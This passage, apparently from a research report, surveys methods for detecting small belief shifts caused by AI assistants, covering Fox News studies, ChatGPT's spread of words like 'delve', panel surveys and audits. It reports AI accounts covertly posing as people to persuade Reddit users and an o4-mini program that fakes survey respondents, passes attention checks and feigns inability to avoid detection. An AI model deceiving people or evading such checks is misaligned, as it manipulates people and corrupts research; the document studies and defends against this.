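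Comparing the two regions afterwards would suggest an effect of five points, but they already differed by four points at the start. Comparing the first region with its own past would also suggest five points, but support rose by four points in the second region, which didn't have the assistant. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second region's change from the first's and gives an estimate of one point.

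The method assumes that, without the assistant, support would have changed by the same amount in both regions. Nobody can observe this, but researchers can check whether support in the two regions moved in parallel in earlier years. Spillover between the regions would make the estimate too low.

All four percentages contain sampling error. With n people in each of four separate surveys and support near 50%, the combined standard error is about 1/√n. Surveys of 1,000 people could therefore usually detect only effects of about nine points or more, and detecting a one-point effect would take about 78,000 people in each survey. Election results avoid this problem because they count every vote.

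### The Fox News studies

*The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) uses election results from 9,256 American towns. Fox News, a conservative channel, launched in October 1996, and by November 2000 it was on cable in 20% of the towns. Cable companies had limited room for new channels and signed agreements with Fox News at different times, so neighbouring towns often got it in different years. AT&T Broadband, which had taken over a company that signed early, carried it in 32.5% of its towns in the sample, compared with 7.5% for Adelphia, which signed late.

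Between the 1996 and 2000 presidential elections, the Republican vote share rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that got Fox News than in similar towns that did not. Since only about 35% of households could get the channel, the effect on the national result was 0.15 to 0.2 points, or about 200,000 votes. DellaVigna and Kaplan judged that this effect probably decided the close 2000 election.

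Towns that would later get Fox News had not been moving towards the Republicans any faster than the other towns between 1988 and 1992 or between 1992 and 1996. The Republican vote also rose by 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which the channel barely covered. This suggests that the channel shifted viewers' general outlook as well as their opinion of one candidate. Part of the effect came from higher turnout, particularly among conservatives in Democratic areas, so some of the extra votes didn't require anyone to change their mind.

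Such a small effect was detectable because the study covered so many towns. If the change in the Republican share between elections had a standard deviation of five points across towns, a comparison of about 1,850 towns with Fox News and 7,400 without it would have a standard error of 0.13 points and would usually detect an effect of about 0.4 points. Neighbouring towns tend to move together, which raises that threshold, while adjusting for each town's characteristics lowers it. The estimate was still close to the smallest effect the study could detect, and an earlier draft had found no effect.

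Errors in recording exposure can also hide an effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used better records and found that nearly 40% of the places in the original comparison group had Fox News in 2000, and a quarter had had it since 1998. Mistakes of this kind usually make an effect look smaller, because some of the supposedly unexposed people have been exposed. With corrected data, the estimates ranged from 0.26 to 0.36 points, and Martin and Yurukoglu's own model implied that removing Fox News from cable would have cut the Republican vote in 2000 by 0.46 points.

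By 2008, nearly every cable subscriber could get Fox News, so researchers could no longer compare places with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu instead compared places where it had different channel numbers. People watch a channel more if its number is low (say, 25) than if it is high (say, 65). Cable companies often gave new channels the next free number, so Fox News's number depended on when the local system upgraded its equipment and which other channels it was adding at the time.

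Where Fox News had a channel number one standard deviation lower, people watched it for about 2.5 more minutes a week. Among the people who watched more for this reason, the extra minutes raised the Republican share of the vote by 0.3 points. Satellite subscribers had the same line-up nationwide. If cable companies had been responding to local taste, satellite subscribers would have watched Fox News more in places where its cable number was low, but they did not. For the rival channel MSNBC, the estimate was close to zero but too imprecise to rule out an effect.

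In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the effect of removing Fox News rises from 3.59 points in 2004 to 6.34 points in 2008, because the channel's audience grew and its content became more conservative. These estimates are less certain than the 0.3-point estimate because they depend on assumptions about how viewing and ideology affect each other. If they are roughly right, a study from a medium's early years can greatly understate its later influence.

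The two studies show that researchers can detect a shift of less than one point if exposure varies by accident and good records exist. They are less informative about the size of any effect from an assistant's tone, because Fox News stood openly to the right of other television news and chose its own stories, while an assistant's tilt may be slight and affects only the subjects users raise. The channel-number method could help in studying assistants because it works even when almost everyone has access. Similar accidents might include which assistant a phone maker installs as the default, which one an employer licenses, or how high on the page a search engine places its AI summary.

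### Words that ChatGPT favours

ChatGPT became available on 30 November 2022 in most countries at once, so researchers cannot compare towns that got it early with towns that got it late. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024; expanded 2026) compares words instead.

They first measured which words ChatGPT uses more often than people do. They asked OpenAI's models to polish human texts written before ChatGPT's release, then calculated the odds that a text contained each word before and after editing. Editing by GPT-3.5 multiplied the odds that a scientific abstract contained "delve" by about 380. A word's "GPT score" is the logarithm of the ratio of the odds after editing to the odds before, combined across several models, instructions and sets of abstracts. "Delve" had the highest score.

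The researchers next looked for speech that nobody had written with ChatGPT's help. They started with 1.4 million podcast episodes and kept those with at least two speakers and real exchanges between them. They then used a classifier trained on human ratings to remove scripted talk. This left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours. They transcribed all the audio with the same software, because a change in software can look like a change in language. For example, "um" suddenly became more common in YouTube's own transcripts around May 2020, probably because YouTube had begun transcribing it.

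Yakura and colleagues then estimated how often people would have said each word if ChatGPT had not existed. They used a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of unexposed cases that closely matches the exposed case before the event. For "delve", they excluded its closest synonyms and words that ChatGPT strongly favours or avoids. Of the remaining words, they took the 100 whose use had followed the most similar path over the previous six years, and chose the weights that best reproduced the path of "delve". The weighted average after November 2022 is the estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT.

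This prediction is credible if the earlier match was close, speakers did not anticipate the release, and ChatGPT did not change how people used the comparison words. The researchers consider the last condition the hardest to guarantee because ChatGPT could slightly affect all language.

In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% more common than predicted 13 to 18 months after the release, with a margin of error from 22% to 63%. The increase was 32% in education podcasts, which narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and 31% in business podcasts. Sports podcasts showed a slight decrease. To see whether chance could explain the main result, the researchers repeated the analysis treating each of the 100 comparison words as the exposed word. None departed from its prediction as sharply as "delve".

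A 44% increase in a rare word can be a very small change in how people talk. If the synthetic control estimate for "delve" had been 1% of episodes, the actual share would have been 1.44%, less than half a percentage point higher. The margin of error suggests the method could usually detect a relative increase of about 30%. Hundreds of thousands of recordings make that sensitivity possible, and no comparable archive of people's opinions exists.

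The change also went well beyond one word. Of the 36 words with the highest GPT scores, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly, and only two became clearly less common. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, they found no similar acceleration. This makes it unlikely that ChatGPT merely picked up words that were already spreading.

An experiment with 496 people tested whether talking to a chatbot can cause this kind of change. Participants played 12 rounds of a game in which a chatbot described a picture and they picked it out from six. The chatbot used one of two synonyms, chosen at random, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 people had noticed anything about its vocabulary.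 The experiment took place in one session, so it doesn't show how long the habit lasts.

Some of these habits faded in the podcast data. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell below its predicted level, by 15% in science and technology podcasts and by 35% in a sample of all subjects. By then the press and social media had made the word widely known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. GPT-5 uses it less than human writers do. Other words, including "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase", stayed above their predicted levels. If public attention caused part of the reversal, an assistant's habits of hedging or emphasis might last longer than "delve" did, because they are much harder to spot and mock.

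### A narrower range of writing styles

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) examines how much writers differ from one another. Its three studies, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026, cover more than 880,000 texts. In the first, the researchers measured the complexity of about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts, and calculated how much complexity varied within each month.

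Variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, though the pattern differed. SCIMEX's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026) describes an immediate sharp drop, but only the drop in the news articles was statistically significant. Variation among the abstracts had already been falling before the release, and it then fell nearly three times as steeply.

This design has a sudden break but no comparison group, so anything else that changed writing from late 2022 onwards could have contributed to the drop. Sourati and colleagues therefore also tested whether months with more AI-written text preceded falls in variation. They found this pattern in the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not in the news articles, where the initial drop was clearest. The Reddit series is only 83 months long, which is short for a test that predicts each month from the previous 20.

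A second, controlled study gives firmer evidence about the cause. The researchers asked three AI models to polish texts written before ChatGPT's release. Polishing reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%, while a standard measure of similarity in meaning stayed above 0.95 out of 1 in 87% of comparisons. AI editing can therefore make writing more uniform while largely preserving its content. But similarity scores may miss small changes in emphasis, which matter most for tone.

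### From words to beliefs

A change in vocabulary is good evidence of exposure. The podcast study shows that a wording habit can spread from one company's models into unscripted conversation, and the experiment shows that people can pick up such a habit without noticing. Together, these findings are serious evidence that an assistant's style can measurably affect a population.

Increased use of "delve" is weak evidence of a belief shift, because the word doesn't favour a side on any issue. People probably resist changing their minds about immigration more than saying "mug" instead of "cup", since changing their minds may mean rejecting earlier reasons and disagreeing with friends. Beliefs can also change without any change in vocabulary, so a study of words could miss a shift in opinion.

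Politically loaded synonyms would be more informative. American Republicans often say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". If an audit found that assistants strongly preferred one of these terms, researchers could track it in podcasts as Yakura and colleagues tracked "delve". They would still need to ask speakers about the tax itself, because someone can adopt the usual name for a policy without supporting it.

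AI editing also makes text a less reliable guide to what its author thinks. In their later studies, Sourati and colleagues found that classifiers inferred authors' traits, such as personality and political leaning, less accurately after AI rewriting. A researcher who estimates public opinion from posts or letters could therefore detect an apparent shift that came entirely from editing.

This problem affects the study that comes closest to measuring opinions. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 people on Reddit's largest political forum. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare the change around ChatGPT's release with the change around the same date a year earlier. After the release, liberal authors' comments became more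 liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative, while hostility declined. Comments that looked AI-assisted tended to echo the post they were answering, as one would expect from assistants that agree too readily.

The political change was equivalent to moving the median author on each side into the most extreme 30% of that side. If authors' positions follow a bell curve, that is about 0.5 SD, more than the 0.36 SD that a single openly persuasive conversation produced in the eight-week experiment. Beliefs across a whole forum are unlikely to have changed that much within three months of ChatGPT's release.

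The method is another reason for caution. Wang and colleagues scored comments by counting phrases that Democrats or Republicans prefer in Congress, so a change in wording can register as a change in position. Longer comments are also more likely to contain such a phrase, and comments by the less active users, who accounted for most of the polarisation, became longer. The AI-text detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being written by a human, even though three of the four periods in the design came before ChatGPT. The researchers argue that errors in individual comments average out, but they would not if the errors were systematic.

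The midterm elections could also explain the change, because Americans voted three weeks before ChatGPT's release and the comparison year had no midterms. Wang and colleagues ran several tests that they believe make this explanation unlikely. The study measures only what people posted. A user who asks ChatGPT to sharpen a reply may publish a more extreme comment without changing their opinion.

### Bans, outages and new versions

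The clearest interruption in access to an AI assistant came in Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns from 31 March to 28 April 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) used the ban to study software developers, comparing Italy with France and Portugal. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) also examined developers' output, and noted that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot remained available. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) found that output fell only briefly, because Italians got around the block with tools such as Tor, which hides a user's location.

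None of these studies measured opinions. No published study appears to have used a ban, an outage or a new version to estimate an assistant's effect on what people believe.

The Italian ban would have been a poor opportunity to measure shifts in opinion anyway. Suppose 10% of Italians used ChatGPT in early 2023, and losing it for a month moved their opinions by one point. National opinion would have moved by 0.1 points. Detecting that would take four surveys of about 7.8 million people each, two in Italy and two in a comparison country. Surveying only users would reduce the number to about 78,000 each. But larger samples could not separate the ban's effect from that of other Italian news that April. A short ban, like a short abstention experiment, also misses any influence that persists after people stop using the assistant.

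Outages are even less promising because they last only hours. New versions are better candidates because some change an assistant's manner abruptly, and the change can last for months. As in the proposed abstention study, researchers could use an audit to choose topics, then compare those where the assistant's tilt changed with those where it did not. Non-users would be a second comparison group.

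Such a study would have to avoid major political events, which change what people ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared AI conversations from just before and just after the announcement of the 2024 US presidential election winner. The share of conversations about politics jumped in the United States and elsewhere, but the positions and emotions that users expressed changed mainly among Americans. If a company had released a new model that week, an analyst could easily have attributed these changes to the model instead of the election.

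### Would anyone have noticed?

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in the world as it is in experiments, its effects should be visible by now. The evidence includes the 2026 midterm results described earlier, which showed no sign of a benefit from at least $187 million of AI-generated advertisements. Similarly, in OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far their content had spread. Tadepalli also asks whether anyone has ever changed their mind because of an anonymous bot account.

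The weight this absence deserves depends on how likely observers were to notice an effect if there was one. Suppose they would notice a ten-point effect on votes 90% of the time, and would mistakenly see an effect 5% of the time when there was none. Seeing nothing then multiplies the odds of a ten-point effect, relative to no effect, by 0.10/0.95, or about a tenth. If they would notice a half-point effect only 6% of the time, the multiplier is 0.94/0.95, or about 0.99. Tadepalli's evidence therefore counts strongly against the idea that AI messages are already swinging elections by large margins, but it barely changes the odds of a half-point shift.

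Another weakness of Tadepalli's comparison of the midterm results with the polls is that it can detect only changes the polls missed, such as a late swing. If an assistant's tone had slowly moved voters by three points over two years, the final polls would already have included those three points, and the gap between polls and results would not have changed.

Observers can also miss persuasion because they don't recognise it as AI. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posed as people, with invented life stories, and seem to have been more persuasive than 98% of the forum's real users. The people they persuaded had invited arguments, so the result may not extend to people who haven't. But a reader who remembers only clumsy bots has a biased sample.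 Linch still trusts the general impression that effects in the world are weak more than the experiments, with moderate uncertainty. That impression is reasonable evidence about campaigns and salesmanship, where success is usually easy to see, but it is poor evidence about an influence spread too thinly for anyone to notice.

Fox News had an estimated effect of at most 0.2 points on the national vote in 2000, which was too small for anyone to pick out from the national result. In the towns studied, the Republican share rose by 3.5 points between the two elections for all reasons combined. DellaVigna and Kaplan found the effect only by comparing thousands of towns that had received the channel at different times. An equivalent study of assistants would need a record of who received which assistant or version, an accidental reason for the difference, and votes or opinions for the same people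 or places. No one appears to have assembled such a record yet.

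## Panel surveys of users and non-users

A panel survey asks the same people the same questions several times. It can show whose opinions changed, how much those people used an assistant, and roughly whether the use or the change came first. It doesn't randomize who uses an assistant, so researchers need other ways to deal with self-selection.

### What a second interview adds

A single poll can show that users and non-users hold different beliefs, but not why. KFF (2026), an American health policy organisation, found that people who used AI chatbots for health information at least weekly were more likely than non-users to believe false claims about vaccines. The chatbots may have misled them, but these beliefs were also more common among people without a doctor or other health provider they trusted. Of them, 39% thought it definitely or probably true that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine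 had been proven to cause autism, compared with 24% of people who had such a provider. People without a trusted doctor have an obvious reason to ask a chatbot, so distrust of doctors could explain both the chatbot use and the beliefs.

By interviewing the same people twice, researchers can measure how each person's answers changed and apply difference-in-differences to users and non-users instead of regions. Users may differ from non-users in age, schooling or temperament. If such a trait doesn't change and affects opinion equally in both years, it adds the same amount to both of a person's answers, and subtracting one answer from the other removes its effect.

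### People who were already changing

Subtraction doesn't remove influences that change over time. A student may start using ChatGPT for coursework the same month she leaves home and makes friends with different politics. Her opinions then change, but they might have changed just as much without the assistant.

Angrisani, Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Gaps in large language model awareness, usage, and perceptions*, surveyed a representative panel of 12,224 US residents in two waves a year apart. Men, younger adults, Democrats and people with degrees, high incomes or analytical jobs were more likely to use AI models, and many of these gaps were widening. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that Democrats reported using AI at work more than Republicans did, but the gap disappeared once the analysis accounted for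 education, industry and occupation. It is much harder to adjust for influences that no survey asked about, such as a new circle of friends.

An extra interview before people take up an assistant can reveal some of the problem, as these invented averages show:

| | January 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took up an assistant during 2026 | 50 | 52 | 54 |
| People who never used one | 50 | 50 | 50 |

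The 2025 interviews show that future users' beliefs were already shifting by two points a year before they started using the assistant. If the panel had begun in January 2026, researchers would have attributed a two-point shift to the assistant. Earlier interviews wouldn't separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of new friendships in the student's case, because both began at the same time.

### The random-intercept cross-lagged model

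Many people's use of an assistant rises and falls, so researchers can also use a panel to test whether unusually heavy use comes before a change in opinion. The traditional tool is the cross-lagged panel model, which predicts each person's opinion in one wave from their opinion and use in the previous wave, and predicts their use in the same way.

*A critique of the cross-lagged panel model* (Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman, 2015) shows that this model can produce spurious effects when people have lasting differences. Suppose that use has no effect on opinion, and that each person's use and opinion vary randomly around steady levels. Opinions in any two waves correlate at 0.6. Use and opinion correlate at 0.2, within or between waves, because the same kinds of people tend to use assistants and hold the opinion. After adjusting for earlier opinion, the model estimates the effect of use as (0.2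 − 0.6 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.2²), or about 0.08 SD of opinion for each SD of use. In a panel of about 750 people, this spurious effect would usually be statistically significant. The error arises because one earlier answer measures a person's steady view imperfectly, so adjusting for it removes only part of the lasting difference between people.

The random-intercept version separates each person's usual level from their ups and downs, and looks for effects only in the latter:

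bₜ = αbₜ₋₁ + βuₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Here bₜ is how far a person's opinion in wave t lies from their usual opinion, and uₜ₋₁ is how far their use in the previous wave lay from their usual use. Both exclude changes in the panel average. The coefficient α measures how much of an unusual opinion carries over to the next wave, β measures the effect of unusual use, and eₜ covers everything else. The person's usual level is the "random intercept". A matching equation predicts use from earlier opinion. The model needs at least three waves.

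Suppose a hypothetical respondent normally consults an assistant five times a week and rates nuclear power at 60. In March she consults it ten times a week. If β is positive, her April rating should be higher than we would predict from her usual rating and her March rating.

The choice of model can change a study's conclusion. In *Disentangling the Longitudinal Relationship Between Social Media Use* (2026), Matthes, Nanz and colleagues analysed a three-wave panel with both a traditional model and a random-intercept model. The traditional model showed positive links between social media use, political expression and political participation, but the random-intercept model showed no such links within individuals.

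*A Panel Study on the Dynamics of Social Media Use*, conducted in Chile, did find that social media use and conspiracy thinking each predicted the other within individuals. It had only 331 participants. By the earlier formula for correlations, a sample of that size would usually detect only correlations of about 0.15 or more, so the effect is either fairly large or overestimated.

Researchers still disagree about which model to use. *The Within-Between Dispute in Cross-Lagged Panel Research and How to Move Forward* (Hamaker, 2023) reports that defenders of the traditional cross-lagged panel model cite the many psychological theories about longer-lasting differences. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* rejects such defences.

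The random-intercept model can miss slow belief shifts. Suppose someone has used an assistant heavily every week for three years, and her opinion may have moved by three points in that time. If her use stays constant during the panel, the model treats both her heavy use and her shifted opinion as her usual level, so she contributes nothing to β, the estimated effect of use on opinion. A result of zero would therefore mean only that temporary changes in use had no detectable effect. The traditional model does use lasting differences between people, but it can't separate the assistant's influence from self-selection. It would be better to start a panel before its members take up assistants and keep it going for years.

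### What panels of AI users have found

No published panel appears to have tested whether using an assistant changes political beliefs. The closest studies concern loneliness. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

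Two measures of closely related feelings thus suggested different causal explanations in the same people over the same period. A panel survey of political beliefs could have the same problem if it used only one question per issue.

A six-month study of 3,533 Japanese adults, *Investigating the relationships of ChatGPT usage for various purposes with well-being*, distinguished between ways of using ChatGPT. Asking it questions and seeking its advice were indirectly associated with lower well-being, through increased loneliness. A measure of total use could have hidden this pattern. The study related changes in use to changes in feelings over the same months, so it cannot show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier or people turned to ChatGPT because they were lonelier.

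The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to measuring beliefs. It reports surveys of 1,330 US adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July, and breaks down the results by how much people used AI. The questions are about attitudes to AI itself, and people who like AI are more likely to use it, so it is particularly hard to tell whether using AI changed people's attitudes or their attitudes led them to use it.

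Researchers can reduce the selection problem by adding random assignment to a panel. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a three-wave study of 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45, in which researchers encouraged randomly chosen participants to follow five progressive-minded social media creators for four and a half months. Researchers could similarly encourage randomly chosen non-users to try an assistant, but many people ignore encouragement. If encouragement raised use by 20 percentage points, the average difference between the groups would be only a fifth of the assistant's effect on those who started because they were encouraged. Detecting that difference would take 25 times as many people as a study in which everyone followed their assignment.

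### How large a panel needs to be

Detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 SD from the eight-week experiment requires about 13,600 people in each of two equal groups (15.68 / 0.034²).

Adjusting for an earlier measurement of the same opinion considerably reduces the number of people researchers need. If the earlier and later measurements have a correlation of r, the earlier one accounts for a share r² of the variation in the later one, and researchers need only 1 − r² times as many people. With r = 0.8, that is 36%, or about 4,900 in each group. Subtracting the earlier answer from the later one is slightly less efficient and requires about 5,400. If r is below 0.5, subtraction makes the comparison noisier than ignoring the earlier answer would.

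Yes-or-no questions provide less information. When support is near 50%, a difference of one percentage point is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it in a single survey takes about 39,000 people in each group.

The table shows the smallest effect that several real panels would usually detect if half their members used an assistant and everyone answered. An even split is realistic in the United States, where about half of adults use chatbots. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 with an earlier measurement.

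| Panel | People | Later survey alone (SD) | Adjusted for earlier opinion (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angrisani and colleagues | 12,224 | 0.051 | 0.030 |
| *How social media creators shape mass politics* | 4,716 | 0.082 | 0.049 |
| Japanese study of ChatGPT and well-being | 3,533 | 0.094 | 0.057 |
| Folk and Dunn, all participants | 2,149 | 0.12 | 0.072 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer wave | 1,320 | 0.15 | 0.092 |
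| Chilean study of conspiracy thinking | 331 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

Only the largest could detect 0.034 SD, and only if it had asked about the relevant opinion in both waves.

These figures are optimistic because people drop out. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* reports that 979 of Folk and Dunn's 2,149 participants, or 46%, completed all four surveys. At that rate, a panel would have to recruit nearly 11,000 people per group to end with 4,900. Recruiting more people would not correct for any differences between those who left and those who stayed.

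Most users may also have had little exposure to political answers. Around the 2024 UK general election, 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of eligible voters, used chatbots for political information, according to a survey of 2,499 adults in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If an assistant moved those people by 0.034 SD and its other users not at all, the average shift among users would be 0.011 SD. Detecting this shift by comparing all users with non-users, without an earlier measurement, would take about 132,000 people in each group. Asking people what they use an assistant for would avoid most of this dilution, if they can remember.

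### How well people report their own use

People are bad at estimating how much they use media. Prior (2009), in *The Immensely Inflated News Audience*, compared surveys about television news with Nielsen ratings, which came from meters attached to the television sets in about 5,000 households. The meters showed that 30 to 35 million Americans watched the evening network news on an average weekday in 2000, while survey answers put the number between 85 and 110 million for most of the year. People aged 55 and over overstated their viewing by a factor of two, and those aged 18 to 34 by a factor of more than eight.

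Prior's companion paper, *Improving media effects research through better measurement* (2009), used experiments within two surveys and traced people's exaggeration of their news exposure to poor recall and faulty rules of thumb. Vanity does not seem to be the cause. Assistant use may be similarly hard to recall, since it often consists of brief exchanges in the middle of other tasks.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies* (Parry, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) pooled 44 studies that measured digital media use, mostly of phones and social media, through both self-reports and automatic logs. The correlation between the two was only 0.38. The average self-report was within 5% of the logged average in only three of 49 comparisons. The other 46 were evenly divided between overestimates and underestimates, so researchers can't correct self-reports by adjusting them all by the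 same factor.

Errors in how people report their assistant use can make a real effect look much smaller. If the logs are accurate and the reporting errors are unrelated to opinion, the survey correlation is the true correlation multiplied by 0.38. A true correlation of 0.10 between assistant use and a belief would appear as 0.038, and detecting it would take about 5,400 people instead of 784.

Reporting errors that differ between groups can also make an effect appear where none exists. Suppose young and old people each average two hours a week with an assistant, but the young report six hours and the old report three. If young people are also more supportive of some policy, heavier use will appear to predict support even though it doesn't. Prior warned that apparent media effects could arise in this way.

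Measuring changes between panel waves removes constant errors in reported use but makes random errors more damaging. If someone always overstates her use by three hours, the exaggeration cancels when researchers subtract one report from the other. Suppose that true use has a variance of 1 across people and that random errors add 0.5 to the variance of each report. Two-thirds of the variation in a single survey is then real, and an estimated effect of use shrinks to two-thirds of its true size. If true use in two waves has a correlation of 0.8, the real changes have a variance of only 0.4, while the error variances of the two reports add up to 1. Only 29% of the variation in reported change is then real, and the estimated effect shrinks to 29% of its true size.

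Researchers can record AI use automatically instead of relying on people to recall it. GESIS, a German social science institute, runs a panel that combines survey answers with web-tracking data, which it describes in *Digital technologies and sampling*. A list of visited pages can show when someone opened ChatGPT, but not what it answered. Linking surveys to an AI company's records could show both.

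### Survey answers written by AI

AI also threatens the surveys. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that used OpenAI's o4-mini model to complete online surveys. The program gave each simulated person an age, income, education and home state, kept a record of earlier answers to keep later ones consistent, and typed with plausible pauses and mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

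Westwood then calculated that in seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents, between 10 and 52 fake answers would have been enough to change which candidate was ahead. Small belief shifts are just as easy to fake. If real support for a policy is 50%, and 2% of the respondents in a sample are programs that always answer in favour, the survey will show 51% support.

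Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that completing one survey is much easier for a fake respondent than staying in a managed panel, where companies check devices, keep each member's history and look for suspicious patterns across many surveys. This matters for research on slow belief shifts because a fake member would have to remain plausible for months or years. But the reply does not test how well these defences work, and one of its authors works for the survey platform Prolific. Westwood also considers samples recruited through postal addresses much safer than online samples that anyone can join.

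The best evidence on how often AI agents answer online surveys comes from Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*. They tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that caught AI without catching many humans. One checked for unnatural typing, and two used instructions hidden in transparent text that only software would read. Only 2.4% of the people failed any of these tests. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% on a service that recruits through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Some of those who failed may have been humans who pasted in text or looked up answers.

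Six agents whose designers had not seen the survey were caught every time. An agent whose designer knew all the tests was never caught, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a human, and cost $6.23 to earn a $1 payment. That cost would be a much stronger deterrent to someone who wanted the payment than to someone who wanted to influence the result, and it will probably fall. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, likewise found that text detectors did little better than guessing when agents imitated a whole person, although the agents' behaviour still left traces.

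Zhang and colleagues also showed that suspect answers can bias the results. They asked whether it was ethical to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 among Mechanical Turk respondents and 0.86 among people interviewed in person. After they removed respondents who had failed a test, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average.

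In a study of assistants, this bias could easily resemble the effect that researchers expect to find. People who use assistants most are presumably also the most likely to let one answer a survey, and Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% admitted to using AI for open-ended questions. Suppose 3% of users and no non-users hand a political survey to an assistant. If the assistant picks the favourable answer 80% of the time, and people in both groups pick it 50% of the time, support among users will appear to be 50.9%. That false difference is almost as large as the one-point effect of covert argument in the eight-week experiment. If the practice spread between waves, users would appear to move towards the assistant's position even though none had changed their mind. Interviewing a random part of the panel in person would help researchers detect this.

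## Audits of what assistants say and models of how a tilt spreads

An audit sends an assistant a fixed set of questions and scores the answers. Because it measures the assistant and not its users, nobody has to recruit respondents, keep them for years or check that they are human. A few thousand answers can reveal a small tilt, as the earlier two-point example showed, but they don't show what anyone believes. To estimate how a tilt affects beliefs, researchers have used mathematical models of how it passes from person to person. The results depend heavily on the models' assumptions about people.

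### How to run an audit

The auditor writes the questions once and uses the same ones in every audit. If the questions changed between two audits, the score could change even though the assistant had not.

Most political audits use mirrored pairs of requests, such as one for an essay in favour of stricter gun laws and one for an essay against them. The auditor compares the two answers for depth, evidence, caveats and warmth. A habit that affects both answers equally, such as heavy hedging, then doesn't count as a tilt. However, the evidence may be stronger on one side, so treating both sides equally isn't always accurate. A change in the gap between the two answers from one version of an assistant to the next is easier to interpret than the gap itself, because the evidence on most issues doesn't change that quickly.

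Assistants answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor has to ask repeatedly. Suppose an auditor can collect 1,000 answers, and the chance of a favourable answer varies between questions with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points around an average of 50%. Asking 1,000 different questions once gives a sampling error of 1.6 points. Asking 200 questions five times each gives an error of 2.5 points, because it covers fewer questions. For comparing an assistant before and after an update, though, reusing the same 200 questions is much better than choosing 200 new ones. If the update affects all the questions about equally, the differences between questions cancel out, and the error in the comparison is 1.8 points instead of 3.5.

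The auditor next scores the answers with an automatic scorer. To check that scorer, people with different politics should score a sample of the answers by the same rule, without knowing which version of the assistant wrote them. The auditor then has to keep the scorer unchanged, because if an AI scorer and the assistant both change in the same month, a new score could reflect either change.

Finally, the auditor repeats the whole test for every new version, and preferably between versions too, since an assistant that searches the web can give different answers when the web changes. Before the 2026 midterms, the *Washington Post* tested which sources chatbots cited in answers about the election (quoted in Werdmuller, 2026, *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*). ChatGPT cited a website called the Ballot Brief in 22% of its answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it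 in 75%. One man, a former marketing chief of the video platform Rumble, runs the site and uses AI to write it. Claude relied on established voter guides from nonprofit groups in the first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second, a change that a single audit would have missed.

For *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) asked three assistants for the latest news on 24 topics at eight o'clock every evening for a week in May 2025, and ran the same searches on Google News. GPT-4o-Mini drew on about 11 outlets per topic, compared with 20 for Google News. It also favoured right-leaning outlets more than Google News did, while Gemini leaned modestly to the left. Daily repetition helps an auditor learn how much the sources vary from day to day, which is necessary for recognising an unusual change.

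### Adding up small changes

An auditor who reruns a test every week could check each score separately, but a small lasting change might never make any single score look unusual. A cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s for monitoring factory output, adds up the small departures instead:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k)

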